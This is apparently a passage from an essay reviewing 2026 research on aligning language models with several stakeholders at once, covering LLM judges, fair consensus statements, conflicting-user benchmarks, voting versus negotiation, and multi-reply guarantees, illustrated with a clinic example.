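Someone still has to supply the utilities. Developers often ask a language model to judge how good a reply is for everyone at once, which leaves each person's weight up to the model. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They wrote 60 plans, rewrote each in 55 ways that left its content unchanged, and had three models score the versions.

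For plans of medium and high quality, the variance in scores between rewrites was 1.87 times as large with eight travellers as with two. In one case with three travellers, changing only the order in which the plan discussed them moved Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. So a procedure without offers can still fail a kind of order test, because its result can depend on whom the text mentions first.

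Zheng and colleagues propose having a model estimate each person's satisfaction without considering the others, then having software combine the estimates using weights fixed before anyone sees a reply. A person whose demands are harder to satisfy gets a larger weight. In their example, a plan gives three travellers satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. Equal weights would give the plan an overall score of 0.72, but the first traveller has the most demands and gets a weight of 67%, which lowers the score to 0.55.

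Fixed weights make the trade-off visible but remove only a small part of the noise, because changes in the judge's weights explained between 2% and 7% of the variance in scores. The formula also gives more weight to people who claim more strict requirements, so people at a clinic that used it would soon describe every preference as a strict requirement. If the second traveller in the illustration claimed as many strict requirements as the first, that traveller's weight would rise from 9% to 42%.

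The method did help in training. Zheng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B model on 6,000 travel requests and tested it on 650 others. Before this training, the model scored 6.17 for group utility and 48.1 for fairness. Training with one overall judgement as the reward brought the scores to 6.50 and 46.4, while training with separate estimates and fixed weights brought them to 7.07 and 49.8. Zheng and colleagues say that the advantage over an overall judgement grows on harder tasks. The fairness advantage does grow, from 2.7% to 11.2%, but the utility advantage falls from 11.2% to 5.8%. The main comparison has no version with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much the choice of weights contributed.

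### Fair consensus statements

A group may want to agree on a written policy instead of choosing from a list. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build such a text one token at a time. They give a language model each person's written opinion and use the probability the model assigns to a possible statement as that person's utility for that statement.

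Their first method chooses a lottery over statements that maximises the Nash product. Such a lottery is in the core, which means that no coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. In the clinic's table, patients get 0.4 and doctors 0.6 if the assistant always gives the referral. As two of the three groups, they have a share of two thirds of the probability. Putting all of it on the full answer would give each of them 0.667, even if the remaining third were worth nothing to them, so they would object. The lottery with the largest Nash product gives the full answer 42% of the time and the referral 58%. Patients then average 0.65, pharmacists 0.62 and doctors 0.77, and no coalition can object.

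When generating a single statement, Blair and Larson protect the worst-off person instead. At each step, their search scores every partial statement by how well it suits the person it suits least, then keeps the four with the highest scores. They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a statement is under the model that represents a person.

| Method | Perplexity for the worst-off person (lower is better) |
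|---|---|
| Search keeping four partial statements | 2.87 |
| Search looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The Habermas Machine is an earlier system that drafts group statements and improves them through critiques and voting. The comparison favours the new methods because it scores statements by perplexity, and those methods search for statements with low perplexity. The original Habermas Machine statements also came from a different model. The averages cover only three topics.

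The scores also may not reflect what people want. Blair and Larson checked the probabilities against ratings from 42 people who had written about abortion, and they describe the correlation as "still somewhat low". They recommend treating the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

### What models do with conflicting users

A clinic might skip the formulas and trust a capable model to balance its users' preferences. Yang and colleagues tried to help models handle conflicting instructions by giving them a register of each user's role and authority and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts.

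| Model | Accuracy without the procedure | With it | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% | 68.0% | −5.8 (−9.7 to −1.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 81.4% | +3.4 (−0.8 to +7.6) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% | 45.5% | −4.0 (−9.0 to +1.2) |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% | 67.5% | +7.3 (+2.1 to +12.5) |

The procedure clearly helped one model and hurt another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when job titles contradicted the authority levels in the prompt, for example when an intern outranked a manager. The other three models showed no clear change. The drop suggests that Claude partly relied on its own assumptions about seniority. A model asked to balance patients and pharmacists might similarly defer to the pharmacists.

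These users were ranked, so the tests don't show how a model would weigh users of equal rank without being given a rule. The closest test was scheduling a meeting, where all the required participants counted equally. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Four models were also tested with a single organiser who spoke for everyone and had the same calendars, and their success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Keeping track of several people therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. A clinic that has chosen a rule would do better to apply it in ordinary software than to describe it in a prompt.

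### A formula or a negotiation?

Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, argue for voting rules over free negotiation between AI agents, which they describe as opaque and prone to favour agents that speak first or argue well. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, but the experiments with language-model negotiators support part of the case. In those experiments, the choice of model mattered a great deal, though speaking first mattered little. A formula uses no negotiators and always returns the same policy from the same numbers, so anyone can check the result or see the effect of a different weight.

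The usual arguments for bargaining are that it respects consent, finds trades and avoids comparing utilities between people. The third argument is a weak reason to hold negotiations, because maximizing the Nash product and voting also avoid such comparisons.

The argument from trades is stronger, but only for trades that nobody has listed. Maximizing the Nash product already selects the trade of painkillers for kidney doses, but it can't add a new option, such as giving the dose and having a pharmacist call the patient the next day. People who know the clinic might come up with that option during talks, but programs with fixed instructions and a fixed list of offers probably wouldn't.

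Consent is the best argument for bargaining, because a formula can impose a policy that a group would have refused, as averaging does to pharmacists with a phone line. Checking the policy against each group's fallback would catch this, but a right to refuse also protects a group when the clinic has misjudged the group's utilities. This protection requires the group itself to hold the right. If a program accepts an offer on the pharmacists' behalf, that shows only that the offer passed the program's test.

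A formula may also be better at raising total welfare than at protecting small groups. Forster and colleagues cite a study in which a language model acting as mediator could favour marginalised groups, while aggregation tended to favour overall utility. But the study tested only one aggregation rule, and a clinic worried about small groups could choose the rule that protects the worst-off.

The clinic can also combine the two approaches. The groups could use talks to add options, software could apply a published rule to the list, and the groups could then accept or reject the result. This removes the advantage of making the last offer, though if the rule is a Borda count, a group could still try to influence the result by adding near-copies of an option.

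### Offering several replies

An assistant can sometimes avoid the choice by offering several replies and letting the user pick. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026), a model gives k replies and a rival model gives one. The model wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its replies as much as the rival's. Cai and Zheng prove that a suitably trained model can win at least k/(k+1) of the time against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The guaranteed win rate is therefore 50% with one reply, 67% with two and 75% with three.

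The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one reply, and the player whose reply the user likes best gets a point. In a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins with probability 1/(k+1), and no player can do better by changing its policy alone. A rival facing k replies drawn from the equilibrium policy is like a player who has changed its policy alone, so it wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time.

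Drawing several replies from a model trained by NLHF may not help. In the clinic, the model would give the full answer every time. Training has to preserve variety for the replies to differ.

Brodkey and colleagues let the assistant choose for the user, based on what it knows about the groups the user belongs to. With the coffee ratings, this cut the worst-served group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. The gains can be larger when tastes are opposed. If half of users value only reply A and half value only reply B, any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group its preferred reply raises everyone's utility to 1.

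Neither approach settles a disagreement over a shared request. A patient who can choose between a full answer and a referral will usually take the full answer, and the pharmacists object to patients having the full answer at all.
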